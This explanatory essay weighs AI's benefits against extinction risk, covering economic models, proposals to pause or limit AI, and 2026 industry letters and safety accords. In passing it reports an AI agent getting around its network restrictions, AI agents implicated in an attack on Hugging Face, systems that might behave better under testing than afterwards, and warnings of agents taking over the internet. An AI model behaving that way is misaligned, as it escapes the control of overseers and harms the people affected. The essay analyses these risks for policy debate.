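In Jones's second model, people take a single risk of extinction when they first use the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk that would be worth accepting.

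| What AI provides if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and lives of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Unlimited consumption and lives of 200 years | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because the good it can do anyone is limited. Longer lives justify a much greater risk, because they add years of life, which is what extinction would take away. Giving more weight to the future strengthens both effects. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that this lowers the acceptable risk from about 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does.

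The models also imply that people will disagree about how much risk to accept because their circumstances differ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse anything above 0.8%. A labourer with no say in how the world is run might therefore have more reason to accept the risk than the owner of an AI company, provided he would get his share of the growth.

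Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up" and doesn't claim to know whether people should shut down AI. His models leave out safety research and the option of waiting for it. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing while safety improves. He later found an error in his code, and after the correction a pause was worthwhile in some cases where it had not been before.

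### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. He counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity could last a million years, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth about as much as ten thousand years of that future.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today and reaches a very different result. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

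(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. If the risk is already low, it is usually best to launch at once. Otherwise the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years. Very slow progress in safety is a reason to launch sooner, since waiting achieves little. But if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to launch. Bostrom suggests that developers should often move quickly until they have the capability, then pause briefly before using it fully.

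A rough calculation supports a short delay. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. Someone who dies just before the cure arrives loses nearly everything they could have gained from it, so for people alive today, c is about 0.75%. This is below the break-even value of 1.1% in the earlier example, so a two-year delay to lower the risk from 10% to 8% would be slightly worthwhile even if future generations didn't count.

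In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as arguing for faster AI development, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. However, Bostrom doesn't present the paper's result as his final view. The introduction to the online version emphasises that there are other important factors to consider before deciding which timeline would be best overall.

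The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient may choose a dangerous operation for himself, but not for everyone else on the ward, including visitors who aren't ill. Many people alive today would presumably give up some chance of a very long life to improve their grandchildren's chances of having a future. If ordinary medicine or less powerful AI could cure many diseases, people would also lose less by waiting for superintelligence.

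### What developers could hold back from building

Besides waiting, developers could exercise caution by building different kinds of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. It would form theories from data and estimate the probability that a statement is true, without wanting any particular answer to be true. People could use it for research or to supervise AI agents. For example, before an agent ran a program, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the program would cause serious harm, and a simple rule could block it if the chance was too high.

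The main objection is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. An investor could write a short program that uses the predictor to find which of a thousand trades is most likely to make money, carries out that trade, and repeats the process every minute. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue profit. Companies would have commercial reasons to build such systems, since customers will often pay more for finished work than for advice.

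Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, also wants AI to have no preferences of its own, but he expects it to follow instructions and accomplish goals that humans set, according to Common Dreams. Such an AI would have no independent goals, but it could still pursue its assigned goals in ways people don't want, as may have happened in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a different limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would allow systems that are autonomous, general or highly capable, but not systems that are all three at once. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A program may predict protein shapes better than any biologist but be unable to do anything else. In the closing chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre argues that hard global limits could keep AI's general ability at about the human level and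 still allow a large industry. People could go further later, after strong safety guarantees and a global discussion.

Such a limit would be difficult to enforce because autonomy, generality and capability are matters of degree. A company could train a general and highly capable model that only answers questions, then add autonomy with software that lets it use a computer. AI may already have passed the proposed level in some fields. By November 2026, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* credited AI systems with a decade's worth of progress in mathematics within a few months.

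Others want development to stop until someone has shown that it is safe to continue. The Future of Life Institute, which also published Aguirre's essay, organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement. Yudkowsky and Soares also want nations to ban research into better AI algorithms.

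It is hard to say what evidence would show that a system is safe. A drug company can test a drug on a few thousand volunteers because being in a trial doesn't change what the drug does. An AI system might behave better during tests than afterwards, so even a perfect test record would leave doubt about how it would act once nobody could correct it. If no evidence could ever remove that doubt, a temporary ban would become permanent. A badly designed ban could also make things worse. If companies kept buying chips while it was in force, the first system they trained afterwards could be far more powerful than any that researchers had studied.

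Scientists have paused research before. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and most of the work then resumed. But the pause was short, and the biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

None of these precautions would prevent a gradual loss of control, since narrow tools and systems without goals can also replace workers. Preventing that would require decisions about ownership, taxes and which jobs the law reserves for people.

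### Why companies won't slow down alone

Competition is the most common objection to slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many developers think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no company can slow down alone without falling behind. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

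Suppose two companies are developing very powerful AI, and a good outcome is worth 100 in total. They get 50 each if they go at the same speed, but if only one rushes, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe, in which both get nothing, is 4% if neither rushes, 8% if one does and 10% if both do. The table shows one company's expected payoff in each case.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
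|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 48 | 18 |
| It rushes | 74 | 45 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. But if both rush, each can expect a payoff of 45, compared with 48 if both are careful. An agreement to be careful would help both, but each would be tempted to break it.

The result changes if the companies think rushing is much more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 45% when one of them rushes and 50% when both do. If its rival is careful, a company can expect 44 from rushing and 48 from being careful, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. Each would still rush if it thought the other was rushing, because it could then expect 25 from rushing and only 11 from being careful. So they need a way to check on each other more than they need punishments. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that one company's restraint will achieve much, but also a reason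 to seek an agreement.

Safer technology doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival would rationally accept a larger one. An ageing chief executive, for instance, might not live to benefit from a careful approach. If better safety techniques reduced the risk to a level he would accept, he might launch a system he would otherwise have held back, even though it was still too dangerous for everyone else.

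### Letters, pauses and promises

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They included chief executives and chief scientists, and the number later passed 1,200. The signatories say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and they want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

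Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. President Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary.

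Some companies paused part of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July attack. Anthropic said that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses gave engineers time to repair known faults, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

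On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

A group of governments and companies signed a more detailed declaration in Paris on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) includes loss of control among the risks that a common evaluation system should cover. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for employees who want to report dangers.

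Some of these promises are weaker than they appear. Developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. They also agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country that has none. And a company can't shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

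*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's later list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. It also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power and that the signatories set no common limits on risk. According to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026), the French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties.

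### What companies have to obey

Governments can already stop an AI company from releasing a model. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, Fortune reports. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies must also obey ordinary laws against breaking into computers, and California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A lawsuit can make a company pay for damage and be more careful in future, but there might be no courts after an irreversible loss of control.

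Restrictions on release also come too late to prevent some dangers. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, was still being tested inside OpenAI. The shutdown promise in the Paris declaration covers such internal work, but no court can enforce it.
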